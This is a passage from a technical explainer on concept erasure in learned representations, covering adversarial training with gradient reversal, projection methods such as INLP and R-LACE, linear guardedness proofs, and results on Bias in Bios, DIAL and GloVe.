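# Removing concepts from learned representations by adversarial methods: projection, regression and kernels

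## What does it mean to remove a concept from a representation?

A neural network turns its input, such as a word, text or image, into vectors called representations, which its later layers or other programs use in place of the input. GloVe, a public collection of word vectors, represents the word "nurse" with 300 numbers, and the language model BERT can compute a single vector for a whole biography. Representations tend to contain more information than the task requires. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to classify tweets as positive or negative, using data in which the author's race, as estimated from dialect, was uncorrelated with sentiment. A second classifier, given only the network's vectors, still predicted the race label correctly 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

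The aim of concept erasure is to alter representations so that nobody can predict a given concept from them, while keeping the other information. The usual motive is fairness, because vectors that encode gender or race can lead to biased predictions in later tasks, as Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) point out in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. Researchers who study how networks work also delete a concept from a model's internal vectors to see whether the model's behavior changes. Methods differ in how thorough the removal must be. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) define the goal as protection against all adversaries, and find that existing methods are still vulnerable to nonlinear ones. Much of the field has aimed to protect only against linear predictors, for which proofs are easy.

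### Erasers, adversaries and probes

Each example has a label for the concept, such as "female" or "male" for a biography. The eraser is the function that replaces each vector with an altered one. An eraser that maps every biography to the zero vector removes all information about gender, but it also removes everything else, so a method must also specify what to preserve. Usually this is utility, meaning how well the altered vectors still serve a task such as predicting the person's profession.

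Removing a concept can conflict with keeping the other information, however good the method is. If one profession is mostly female and another mostly male, anyone who can read a person's profession from a vector can also make a decent guess at their gender. Simai and colleagues prove their guarantees under the assumption that the information worth keeping is statistically independent of the concept, which they concede is idealized.

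During fitting, a predictor called the adversary is trained to predict gender from the altered vectors, while the eraser is adjusted to make it fail. The eraser is then frozen, and a new predictor, the probe, is trained on its output and tested on new examples. Leakage is the margin by which the probe beats always guessing the majority class. Elazar and Goldberg call the probe an "attacker", and they keep it separate because another predictor may succeed where the adversary failed.

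The eraser and the adversary play a minimax game. The adversary adjusts its parameters to minimize its error in predicting the concept, while the eraser alters the representation to maximize that error. Suppose the third coordinate of a biography vector tends to be higher for women. The adversary uses it to predict gender, so the eraser flattens it. The adversary then uses some combination of the fifth and ninth coordinates, and this repeats until nothing in the vector helps it. Some papers call the eraser the adversary because it works against the predictor, but from here on, the adversary is always the predictor.

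Methods also differ in where they intervene. Elazar and Goldberg changed the network during training. They trained the encoder, the sentiment classifier and the adversary together, using gradient reversal, which pushes the encoder away from whatever helps the adversary. Post-hoc erasure does not change the trained network. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) start from a fixed set of vectors from a model such as GloVe or BERT and learn only an additional function to apply to them. In a deep classifier, that function sits between the trained network and its last layer, and only the last layer needs retraining. Post-hoc erasure also works where there is no task to train on, as with a collection of word vectors. The lack of a task is one reason Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, found adversarial training a poor fit for cleaning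 word vectors.

### Linear guardedness

Linear removal began with word vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied vectors trained on Google News. The arithmetic that completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen" also produces the pairing in their title. They took ten word pairs, including she–he and mother–father, computed the difference within each pair, and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation in these differences. Let $g$ be the unit vector in this direction. To neutralize a word such as "receptionist", they subtracted the part of its vector $w$ that lies along $g$, leaving $w-(w\cdot g)g$, and rescaled the result to length one. They did not neutralize words with gender in their definition, such as "father". Schmidt, whom they credit with independent work, had proposed removing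 gender from the embedding entirely by deleting one dimension for every gender pair.

A classifier does not necessarily rely on the directions that people find meaningful. When Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) deleted up to ten such directions from GloVe, the accuracy of gender prediction did not change significantly. Successful removal therefore needs to be defined in terms of predictors. *Null It Out* defines a set of vectors as guarded against a class of predictors if no predictor in the class can predict the label more accurately than by always guessing the majority label. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) uses expected loss instead of accuracy, which makes it much easier to prove results about guardedness.

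Let $x$ be the representation, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the example belongs to class $i$ and 0 otherwise. A linear predictor outputs $b+Wx$. The representation linearly guards the concept if, for every nonnegative loss that is convex in the prediction, no choice of $b$ and $W$ gives a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. Such losses include squared error and cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers.

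This condition is equivalent to all classes having the same mean vector, and to every coordinate of $x$ having zero covariance with the label. The proof shows that each of the three conditions implies the next, and that the last implies the first.

Start from equal means and call the common mean $\mu$. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so within class $i$

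$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(b+Wx,\,i)\mid \text{class } i\big]\;\ge\; L(b+W\mu,\,i).$$

Averaging over the classes shows that the linear predictor does no better than the constant $b+W\mu$. Equal means therefore imply linear guardedness.

Now suppose that some coordinate $x_j$ has covariance $c\neq 0$ with $y_i$. Predict $y_i$ by $\mathbb{E}[y_i]+s\,(x_j-\mathbb{E}[x_j])$ and leave the predictions for the other classes constant. The expected squared error on $y_i$ is

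$$\mathrm{Var}(y_i)-2sc+s^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j).$$

The best constant achieves $\mathrm{Var}(y_i)$, and a small $s$ with the same sign as $c$ beats it. So guardedness forces every covariance to zero. (Belrose and colleagues run this step through cross-entropy, which spares them the assumption that the variances are finite.) The identity

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,y_i)=P(\text{class } i)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[x_j\mid \text{class } i]-\mathbb{E}[x_j]\big)$$

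closes the circle, because zero covariance then means that each class mean equals the overall mean.

If a linear eraser turns $x$ into $Px$, the covariance with the label becomes $P\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)$, so the eraser achieves linear guardedness exactly when $P$ sends every column of $\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)$ to zero. Many matrices do this, and they differ in how much other information they remove.

The guarantee does not prevent a nonlinear predictor, or even a linear classifier, from recovering the concept. Suppose two classes are equally common and the representation is a single coordinate. The coordinate is always 0 for the first class, while for the second it is $+1$ with probability 0.9 and $-9$ with probability 0.1. Both means are 0, so the coordinate linearly guards the class, but its square determines the class exactly. A threshold at one half also classifies 95% of the examples correctly,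 which the theorem does not rule out because accuracy is not a convex loss. Hiding a concept from every predictor requires the vector and the label to be statistically independent.

### Two designs, and two meanings of "regression"

In the projection approach, the eraser may only delete a subspace. Ravfogel and colleagues write the game as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P}\;\sum_{m}\ell\big(y_m,\;\theta^{\top}Px_m\big),\qquad P=I-W^{\top}W,\quad WW^{\top}=I_k .$$

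Here $m$ runs over the examples, $y_m$ is the concept label, $\theta$ holds the adversary's weights, and $\ell$ is the loss on its score. The $k$ rows of $W$ are perpendicular unit vectors. $P$ deletes the subspace they span and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. The user fixes $k$ in advance. With $k=1$, $P$ performs the same subtraction that Bolukbasi and colleagues performed before rescaling, except that the direction comes from solving the game rather than from hand-picked word pairs.

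The regression approach gives the eraser more freedom and the adversary less. Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019), in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, let the eraser be any matrix $M$ that maps the vector to a shorter one, and add a task label $t$ that the result should still predict. Their objective is

$$\min_{M}\;(1-\lambda)\,J_t(M)-\lambda\,J_y(M),\qquad J_v(M)=\min_{A,\,b}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v-(AMx+b)\big\|^2 .$$

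$J_y$ is the smallest squared error that a linear regressor can reach when it predicts the concept from $Mx$, and $J_t$ is the same quantity for the task. Both have exact formulas, so the eraser is always optimized against the best linear adversary, which training by gradient steps would only approach. The weight $\lambda$ ranges from 0, where only the task matters, to 1, where only the concept matters. Sadeghi and colleagues derive this weighted objective from a constrained problem that minimizes the task error subject to $J_y\ge\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest adversary error allowed. Every $\lambda$ corresponds to some $\alpha$, but a given $\alpha$ may have no matching $\lambda$.

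The word "regression" can be confusing here because the adversary can use squared error in both approaches. The projection game allows many losses, and Ravfogel and colleagues solve the squared-error case under the heading of linear regression, but their eraser is still an orthogonal projection. The regression approach differs by leaving $M$ unrestricted. Ravfogel and colleagues make the same distinction, describing the less constrained map as more expressive and less interpretable than a projection.

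### The data on which methods compete

GloVe word vectors are one of three data sources that recur in the experiments. Ravfogel and colleagues took the 150,000 most common words in GloVe and measured how far each lies along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". They labeled the 7,500 words furthest toward "he" as male-biased and the 7,500 furthest toward "she" as female-biased. Because the labels come from a linear measurement on the vectors themselves, a linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly before any erasure. GloVe is therefore a clean test of linear removal but a poor guide to concepts that a network encodes in more complicated ways.

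*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) is a dataset of 397,340 English biographies collected from the web, with labels that come from outside the network. It covers 28 occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). The task is to predict a person's occupation from the biography without its opening sentence, which names the occupation. In one example, "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse" is removed, and the classifier must rely on her degree and her experience in weight-loss surgery and patient support. The gender labels come from pronouns, and the team acknowledges that this binary scheme erases people who do not fit it. Later experiments use slightly fewer biographies (393,423 in *Null It Out*) because some pages were no longer online.

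The same dataset shows why one might edit vectors instead of the text. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr", then measured the gap, for each occupation, between how often the classifier correctly identified it for women and for men. With the simplest representation, a list of which words occur, the correlation between this gap and the share of women in the occupation fell only from 0.85 to 0.74. In their 2022 experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues predicted gender from BERT vectors of the unedited text with 99.3% accuracy before erasure. Always guessing the majority class would give 53.5% accuracy, so a probe near that figure has learned almost nothing about gender.

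The DIAL tweets have the least direct label. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) gathered 59.2 million geolocated tweets from 2.8 million users in the United States. They had no record of anyone's race, so they fitted a statistical model that combined the words in the tweets with census figures for the small area each tweet came from, typically home to 600 to 3,000 people. They call the census figures a rough proxy for an author's demographics, and stress that not all African Americans speak African-American English and not all its speakers are African American.

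Elazar and Goldberg turned this corpus into two tasks, keeping only tweets whose label had a confidence above 80%. In the sentiment task, the classifier predicts whether a tweet is positive or negative, as determined by its emojis, which are removed from the input. In the mention task, it predicts whether the tweet addressed another user, with the tokens that would reveal this also removed. Both sets are balanced, so chance accuracy is 50%. Success on DIAL shows that an eraser has removed a dialect signal, but does not show that it would hide self-reported race.

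### A running example

A case small enough to solve by hand makes the two designs easier to compare. Let $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and let $n$ be noise, independent of $y$, with mean 0 and variance 1. The representation has two coordinates:

$$(x_1,x_2)=(y+n,\;y).$$

If $y=+1$ and $n=0.5$, the vector is $(1.5,\,1)$. The aim is to remove $y$ and keep $n$, so $y$ represents gender and $n$ represents everything else in the biography.

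The second coordinate is the concept $y$ itself, and the first mixes $y$ with $n$, the information worth keeping. The class means are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and each coordinate has covariance 1 with $y$, so the vector is far from linearly guarded. The coordinates have variances 2 and 1, and their covariance is 1. Because $n$ is independent of $y$, the problem doesn't force a trade-off between removing $y$ and keeping $n$, and any loss of $n$ is due to the eraser's design.

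## Why is training a network against an adversary not enough?

Before post-hoc erasure, the usual way to remove a concept was to train the whole network against an adversary. The technique comes from domain adaptation, where the labeled training data differ from the data of interest, as synthetic images differ from photographs. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, wanted features that look the same for both kinds of image, so that a classifier trained on one would also work on the other. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, used adversarial training to remove sensitive attributes.

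### How gradient reversal works

The network consists of an encoder, which produces the representation, and two classifiers, called heads, that take it as their input: the adversary and a task head, which predicts the task label. Let $L_t$ be the loss of the task head and $L_y$ that of the adversary, and let $\theta_e$, $\theta_t$ and $\theta_a$ be the parameters of the encoder, the task head and the adversary. Each training step changes all three at once:

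$$\theta_e \leftarrow \theta_e-\mu\Big(\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial\theta_e}-\rho\,\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_e}\Big),\qquad \theta_t\leftarrow\theta_t-\mu\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial\theta_t},\qquad \theta_a\leftarrow\theta_a-\mu\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_a}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the step size and $\rho$ sets how much weight the encoder's update gives to increasing the adversary's loss. Each head reduces its own loss. The encoder also reduces the task loss, but the minus sign in front of $\rho$ makes it increase the adversary's loss. With a plus sign, the encoder would reduce the adversary's loss too, which would make the concept easier to predict from the representation.

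Standard training software only minimizes losses, so Ganin and Lempitsky placed a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. On the forward pass, this layer returns its input unchanged. On the backward pass, which carries gradients from the losses back through the network, it multiplies the gradients it receives by $-\rho$. The adversary therefore receives the true gradient and improves, while the encoder receives the reversed one. The layer has no trainable parameters and takes only a few lines of code.

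According to Ganin and Lempitsky, the adversary's loss measures how well the representation hides the concept only if the adversary is optimal for the current encoder. Gradient reversal updates the adversary by one small step for each step of the encoder, so the adversary is not guaranteed to be optimal.

### A fresh classifier recovers the concept

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the adversary's failure showed that the concept had been removed. Their encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a tweet word by word, and each head had one hidden layer. Besides the DIAL tweets, they used PAN16, a collection of tweets by 436 users. Annotators had determined the users' gender and age, mostly from LinkedIn profiles. For every pair of task and concept, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance, and stayed there. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its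 output, using the same architecture as the adversary and the same tweets.

| Task | Concept | Fresh classifier, no adversary in training | Fresh classifier, adversary in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the excess over chance in the first row, but very little in the third. The adversary and the fresh classifier had the same architecture, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the gap between them. The encoder might instead have overfitted, removing the concept completely from the training tweets but not from others. To test this, Elazar and Goldberg trained fresh classifiers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%. Accuracy was still between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the concept remained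 even in the tweets used to remove it. On 166,000 new DIAL tweets, the accuracy for race in the sentiment network rose to 59.7%.

Part of the leak may come from rare words. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment with ten random starts and compared the tweets that at least nine classifiers got right with those on which the classifiers split evenly. The first group contained significantly rarer words. The encoder has few chances to learn to hide a word that is typical of one dialect but seldom occurs in training.

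The gender and age results were less solid than those for race. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) tested the fresh classifiers on tweets from other collections, and on blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. On tweets by 100 new users, the gender classifier reached 52.6%, not significantly better than chance, and most of the other results were also close to 50%. Classifiers trained on a network without an adversary mostly did no better. The original leak may therefore have come from correlations specific to one sample. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, and they do not dispute that adversarial training can fail to remove a concept.

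Adversarial training failed more starkly with BERT. Ravfogel and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict professions on *Bias in Bios* and added a gender adversary through a gradient reversal layer. The adversary was either linear or had one hidden layer of 300 units. Its final accuracy was always below 55%, little better than guessing the majority class. A new classifier then predicted gender with 99.2% accuracy from the network trained against the linear adversary, and 99.6% from the one trained against the hidden-layer adversary. Fine-tuning without an adversary had given 96.9%, so gender was slightly easier to predict after adversarial training.

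Ravfogel and colleagues used this as a baseline for their own method and kept the training settings from ordinary fine-tuning. The 99% is therefore weak evidence about what a carefully tuned adversary could achieve, but much stronger evidence that an adversary's accuracy during training is a poor measure of what remains in the representation.

### How an adversary can fail while the concept remains

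The running example shows how this can happen. If the encoder takes only the second coordinate, which equals the concept $y$, and multiplies it by a number $e$, the representation is $z=ey$. The adversary computes the score $az$ and guesses $y=+1$ if the score is positive. $z$ determines $y$ unless $e$ is exactly zero.

Suppose that $a=1$ and $e=1$, so the adversary classifies every example correctly. If the encoder changes to $e=-1$, the adversary misclassifies every example and its loss is high. But the encoder has not removed any information about the concept, because a new classifier only has to learn the opposite sign to recover it.

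Gradient reversal can produce this flip over and over. The cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+\exp(-ae))$ for every example, and with $\rho=1$ the simultaneous steps are

$$a\leftarrow a+ce,\qquad e\leftarrow e-ca,\qquad c=\frac{\mu}{1+\exp(ae)}.$$

Neither player has a reason to move when $a=e=0$, and at that point the concept is gone. But the squared distance from that point after a step is

$$(a+ce)^2+(e-ca)^2=(1+c^2)(a^2+e^2),$$

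which is larger than before. The players circle the solution and slowly drift away from it. The encoder passes through $e=0$ twice in every circuit but doesn't stop there. Meanwhile the adversary alternates between being right about everything and wrong about everything, and on a small circle its average accuracy is close to 50%.

Nobody has traced the BERT result to such a loop, and a real network can move in many more directions. But Ravfogel and colleagues saw rotation in their own projection game, where the objective did not settle smoothly. To choose an eraser without depending on the moving adversary, they froze the eraser at regular intervals, trained a classifier on its output until the classifier stopped improving, and kept the eraser whose classifier had the highest loss.

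In *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers*, Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti (2021) draw on research into minimax games to argue that simultaneous gradient steps can also miss every local solution, or settle at a point that is not a solution. Small step sizes reduce the rotation but make training slow.

They also prove a theorem about training against an imperfect adversary. Here $J_t$ and $J_y$ are again the smallest possible task and adversary errors, but the predictors no longer have to be linear. Predictors trained by gradient steps generally reach only some larger errors $\tilde J_t\ge J_t$ and $\tilde J_y\ge J_y$. If one encoder minimizes the exact objective $(1-\lambda)J_t-\lambda J_y$ and a second minimizes the same expression in $\tilde J_t$ and $\tilde J_y$, possibly for another $\lambda$, then the second cannot have both a lower task error $J_t$ and a higher adversary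 error $J_y$ than the first.

An encoder that was better on both counts would have a lower value of the exact objective, which the first encoder already minimizes. This argument doesn't depend on how the second encoder was produced, so it applies to any encoder, even a random one. The theorem therefore doesn't show that approximate training gives a worse result. The two encoders may represent different but equally good trade-offs, or the gap between them may be tiny. The theorem also assumes that the first encoder is a global minimum, which gradient training of a deep encoder can't guarantee even when the adversary is exact.

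Sadeghi and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary adversarial training with a version that replaces both heads with regressors solved exactly, then trained fresh classifiers on the frozen encoders. One task was to predict creditworthiness from a German credit dataset without revealing age. After ordinary training, fresh classifiers predicted age with 87.1% accuracy, about the same as from the raw data. With the exact version, they reached 80.1%, slightly below the roughly 81% achieved by guessing. However, the dataset has only 1,000 people, and the 87.1% figure had a standard deviation of 5.7 points over five runs. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to detect a smile without revealing gender, every method hid gender with no loss on the task. Ordinary adversarial training can therefore work, but checking whether it has worked requires training a fresh classifier.

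### Stronger adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by widening its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000. This reduced the leak of gender and age at some widths, but did not help with race in the sentiment network. Raising the weight $\rho$ to 5 left that network unable to learn sentiment. They also tried several adversaries at once, each with a different random start, hoping each would find a different trace of the concept. Five adversaries reduced the accuracy of predicting race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but two raised it to 57.4%, and with ten the network could not learn its task.

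When race was correlated with sentiment in the training data, larger adversaries removed race less effectively than the standard one. Newly trained classifiers recovered race with 73.5% accuracy from a network trained without an adversary, 60.6% from one trained with the standard adversary, and between 63.8% and 69.4% from those trained with wider adversaries. Accuracy was lowest, at 58.6%, when the network was trained against five adversaries together.

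*Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) dampens the interaction between encoder and adversary to make training more stable. It reports better removal than earlier methods but warns that a strong adversary may find information that a weak one missed. As future work, it proposes training against a series of increasingly strong adversaries.

*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) changes the encoder's training objective. It adds a small two-layer network, the scrubber, between BERT and the two heads. Each training step updates the adversary first, then BERT, the scrubber and the task head together. BERT and the scrubber are trained to increase the entropy of the adversary's predicted probabilities, which is highest when all classes get equal probability. An optional second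 term penalizes any probability the adversary gives to the correct class.

The change rewards the encoder for making the adversary's predictions uncertain, whereas gradient reversal also rewards it for making them confidently wrong. In the one-coordinate game, entropy is highest when $ae=0$, and flipping the sign of $e$ does not increase it. With small steps, $e$ shrinks toward zero instead of circling.

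Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their method converges without leaking the concept, but only under strong assumptions. Training must start from a scrubber whose output contains no information about the concept, such as one that outputs only zeros. Training must also converge, and the adversary must be optimal. Gradient training guarantees neither convergence nor an optimal adversary, so the proof does not show that the method removes the concept in practice.

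Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report that, on eight datasets including *Bias in Bios* and DIAL, newly trained probes performed close to chance, while task results stayed similar to the baselines. Akbari and colleagues later got less favorable results when they tested several earlier erasure methods, including Adversarial Scrubbing, with a range of nonlinear classifiers and recorded the highest accuracy any classifier reached. On fine-tuned BERT, even with the best of the earlier methods, a classifier could still predict the concept with accuracy 12 points above chance in the DIAL mention task, 13 in the sentiment task and 14 on *Bias in Bios*.

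The projection and regression approaches instead restrict the eraser and the adversary enough that, for any given eraser, one can compute the best permitted adversary or reliably train it to its optimum.

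## How does the projection approach work?

The projection approach still pits an eraser against an adversary but restricts both to linear operations. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) points out that it combines two earlier lines of work, adversarial training and the deletion of directions by linear projection. In Ravfogel and colleagues' 2022 game, the eraser's projection $P$ deletes $k$ dimensions, and the adversary predicts the concept from the score $\theta^{\top}Px$.

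Choosing $P$ is harder than finding the best $\theta$, which for any given $P$ is an ordinary regression or classification problem. If the loss is convex, every local minimum is global, so standard software can train the adversary to its optimum.

### Which player moves first

Ravfogel and colleagues first published the game under the name "minimax", with the minimum over $\theta$ before the maximum over $P$, as in the formula given earlier. Taken literally, this order makes the adversary fix its weights before the eraser chooses a projection. The eraser can then delete the direction of $\theta$, which makes every score zero. The adversary can do no better than $\theta=0$, against which all projections work equally well, so the solution doesn't identify the subspace that contains the concept.

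In practice, anyone who has the altered vectors can train a new probe on them, so the adversary should move last:

$$\max_{P}\;\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{m}\ell\big(y_m,\;\theta^{\top}Px_m\big).$$

The eraser now chooses $P$ first, and the value of the game is the loss of the best linear adversary that knows $P$. The current version of the paper uses this order and calls the game "maximin".

Ravfogel and colleagues originally took the game to be convex in $\theta$ and concave in $P$, so they believed that the minimum and maximum could be swapped. They credit David Schneider-Joseph, who co-wrote *LEACE*, with spotting the mistake. For a fixed $\theta$, the score is linear in $P$ and the loss is convex in the score, so the loss is also convex in $P$. The eraser is therefore maximizing a convex function, which can have many local maxima. A solution always exists, but games of this general kind are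 NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known for solving all of them. For some losses, however, the solution has a simple formula.

### Squared error: delete the covariance direction

Let $X$ be the matrix with one representation per row, and let $y$ be the vector of labels. Subtract the mean from each column of $X$ and from $y$. Then $X^{\top}y$ is the vector of covariances between the coordinates and the label, multiplied by the number of examples. With squared error, the game is

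$$\max_{P}\;\min_{\theta}\;\|y-XP\theta\|^2 .$$

The adversary can always set $\theta=0$, which gives an error of $\|y\|^2$, so no eraser can push the error above that. With $k=1$, the eraser reaches this limit by deleting the direction $X^{\top}y$:

$$P^{\star}=I-\frac{X^{\top}y\,y^{\top}X}{y^{\top}XX^{\top}y}.$$

We can check this using the gradient of the error with respect to $\theta$, which equals $-2PX^{\top}y$ at $\theta=0$. This is zero when $P=P^{\star}$, because $P^{\star}$ removes $X^{\top}y$. Since the error is convex in $\theta$, $\theta=0$ is a global minimum. The adversary can therefore do no better than ignore the representation and always predict the average label.

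Centering the data matters because the game has no intercept. If the labels are 0 and 1 and the columns of $X$ are not centered, $X^{\top}y$ is the sum of the vectors in the class labeled 1. Deleting that direction may not remove the covariance between $X$ and $y$, so an adversary with an intercept could still succeed.

In the running example, the vector is $(y+n,\,y)$ and its covariance with $y$ is $(1,1)$. Deleting this direction subtracts the average of the two coordinates from each of them:

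$$(y+n,\;y)\;\longrightarrow\;\Big(\frac{n}{2},\;-\frac{n}{2}\Big).$$

The vector $(1.5,\,1)$, for which $n=0.5$, becomes $(0.25,\,-0.25)$. Here the deletion removes the concept completely, so even a nonlinear probe cannot recover it. Doubling the first coordinate gives back $n$. With most real data, the deletion removes only the concept's covariance with the representation and leaves nonlinear traces of the concept intact.

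For a concept with two classes, the covariance between the representation and the label points along the difference between the class means. Projecting out this direction makes the class means equal, which is equivalent to linear guardedness. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, derived the same eraser geometrically and called it mean projection.

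### Rayleigh quotients: delete the top eigenvectors

A Rayleigh quotient is an expression of the form $u^{\top}Au/u^{\top}u$, where $A$ is a symmetric matrix. Its maximum is the largest eigenvalue of $A$, reached when $u$ is a corresponding eigenvector. Several classical methods maximize such a quotient. Principal component analysis does so to find the direction in which the data vary most. Partial least squares, a regression method, finds the direction whose covariance with the label is largest, using $A=X^{\top}yy^{\top}X$, for which $u^{\top}Au=(u^{\top}X^{\top}y)^2$.

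Suppose the adversary maximizes the quotient over the directions that $P$ leaves in place, while the eraser tries to keep this maximum low. Order the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots\ge\lambda_D$, with perpendicular unit eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_D$. The best eraser deletes the first $k$ of them:

$$P^{\star}=I-\sum_{d=1}^{k}v_dv_d^{\top}.$$

The adversary's maximum is then $\lambda_{k+1}$, and removing any other $k$ dimensions would not lower it. Removing $k$ dimensions always leaves a $(D-k)$-dimensional subspace, while $v_1,\dots,v_{k+1}$ span a $(k+1)$-dimensional one. These dimensions add up to more than $D$, so the two subspaces share at least one direction, along which the quotient is at least $\lambda_{k+1}$.

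In the paper, the signs are reversed, so the adversary minimizes the quotient and the eraser deletes the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. With the matrix $A$ given above, that would delete directions unrelated to the label and leave the concept in place. Putting a minus sign in front of $A$ corrects the result. The sum in the lemma must also run over the $k$ deleted eigenvectors, as it does in the current version. An earlier version summed to $D-k$.

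With a single label, $A$ has only one nonzero eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector points along $X^{\top}y$. Partial least squares therefore deletes the same direction as squared error when $k=1$. A larger $k$ would only remove additional, arbitrary directions. If the label is a vector, as with several classes, more than one eigenvalue can be nonzero, and the eraser may have to delete several directions.

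### INLP and why it deletes too much

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which became the main method for comparison. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representations, then removes the direction of the classifier's weight vector from them. It repeats this with a new classifier on the altered representations until no new classifier can beat guessing the majority class. Each round projects the data onto the classifier's nullspace, which is the set of vectors to which the classifier assigns a score of zero.

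Each new weight vector is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so the rounds together also form an orthogonal projection. With two classes, each round removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues argue that projecting orthogonally onto the nullspace is the least harmful way to disable a given classifier, because it moves each vector to the nearest point where the classifier's score is zero. But disabling one classifier doesn't disable the others, and guardedness doesn't require the vectors to end up in a particular subspace. *LEACE* uses that freedom to change the vectors less than an orthogonal projection generally can.

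With squared error, the first classifier has the weights $(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}y$, so INLP deletes this direction instead of $X^{\top}y$. The inverse matrix accounts for correlations between coordinates, so a coordinate gets little weight if the others already supply its information. This is sensible for prediction but not for erasure, because a coordinate with little weight can become useful once the others are gone. The two directions coincide only if $X^{\top}y$ is an eigenvector of $X^{\top}X$, as happens when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

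The running example shows how much this can cost. The second coordinate equals $y$, so the best regressor uses it alone and has the weights $(0,1)$. INLP deletes that coordinate and leaves

$$(y+n,\;0).$$

The remaining coordinate has variance 2 and covariance 1 with $y$, so it explains $1^2/2$ of the variance of $y$. If $n$ follows a normal distribution, the sign of $y+n$ matches $y$ in 84% of cases. A second round deletes the first coordinate as well, which leaves the zero vector. INLP has then removed two dimensions and lost both $y$ and $n$, whereas deleting the single direction $(1,1)$ removed $y$ and kept $n$.

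Ravfogel and colleagues show that INLP is optimal for partial least squares. In that setting the adversary's best direction is $X^{\top}y$, so disabling the current adversary also removes the covariance that any other adversary would rely on. *Null It Out* notes that INLP resembles partial least squares, but it uses trained classifiers rather than covariance on the grounds that they are better suited to classification. For erasure, however, covariance turns out to be the better way to choose which directions to remove.

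Replacing squared error with a classifier does not solve the problem. For the GloVe experiments, *Null It Out* used a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the plane that separates the classes with the widest gap. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that when the classes are separable, this plane depends only on points at the outer edges of the two classes. Most points therefore have no influence on it, whereas mean projection takes every point into account. Deleting the SVM's direction guarantees only that the next linear classifier will make at least one mistake, which is far short of linear guardedness.

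Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the gender experiments from *Null It Out* using both mean projection and INLP. A single mean projection was enough to linearly guard gender in GloVe, while INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds. INLP appeared better on some other tests, as similarities between its altered vectors correlated more strongly with human judgments of word similarity (0.489 compared with 0.373) and it reduced some stereotyped associations further. But applying random projections after mean projection produced similar improvements, so much of INLP's apparent advantage came from deleting dimensions with no particular connection to gender.

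A few extreme points can pull a class's mean away from most of its points, so a classifier may still separate most examples even when the class means are equal. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose replacing each mean with a Tukey median, a central point that has many data points on both sides of every plane through it. This guarantees a minimum number of misclassifications after the projection, but for two classes of 7,500 words in 300 dimensions, that minimum is only 25 words. The Tukey median also takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, and they recommend mean projection in practice.

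### R-LACE: a relaxed game for classification

The most common probe for a concept such as gender is logistic regression. If the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, its loss gives the game

$$\max_{P}\;\min_{\theta}\;\sum_m\log\!\big(1+\exp(-y_m\,\theta^{\top}Px_m)\big).$$

There is no formula for the best $\theta$, so Ravfogel and colleagues solve the game by gradient steps. But a gradient step from a projection generally produces a matrix that isn't a projection, and the average of two different projections isn't one either. Their method, Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure (R-LACE), therefore searches a larger set of matrices.

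Write $P=I-Q$, where $Q$ is the projection onto the part that $P$ deletes. $Q$ has $k$ eigenvalues equal to 1, and the rest are 0. R-LACE also allows eigenvalues between 0 and 1, as long as they add up to $k$. The resulting set is called the Fantope:

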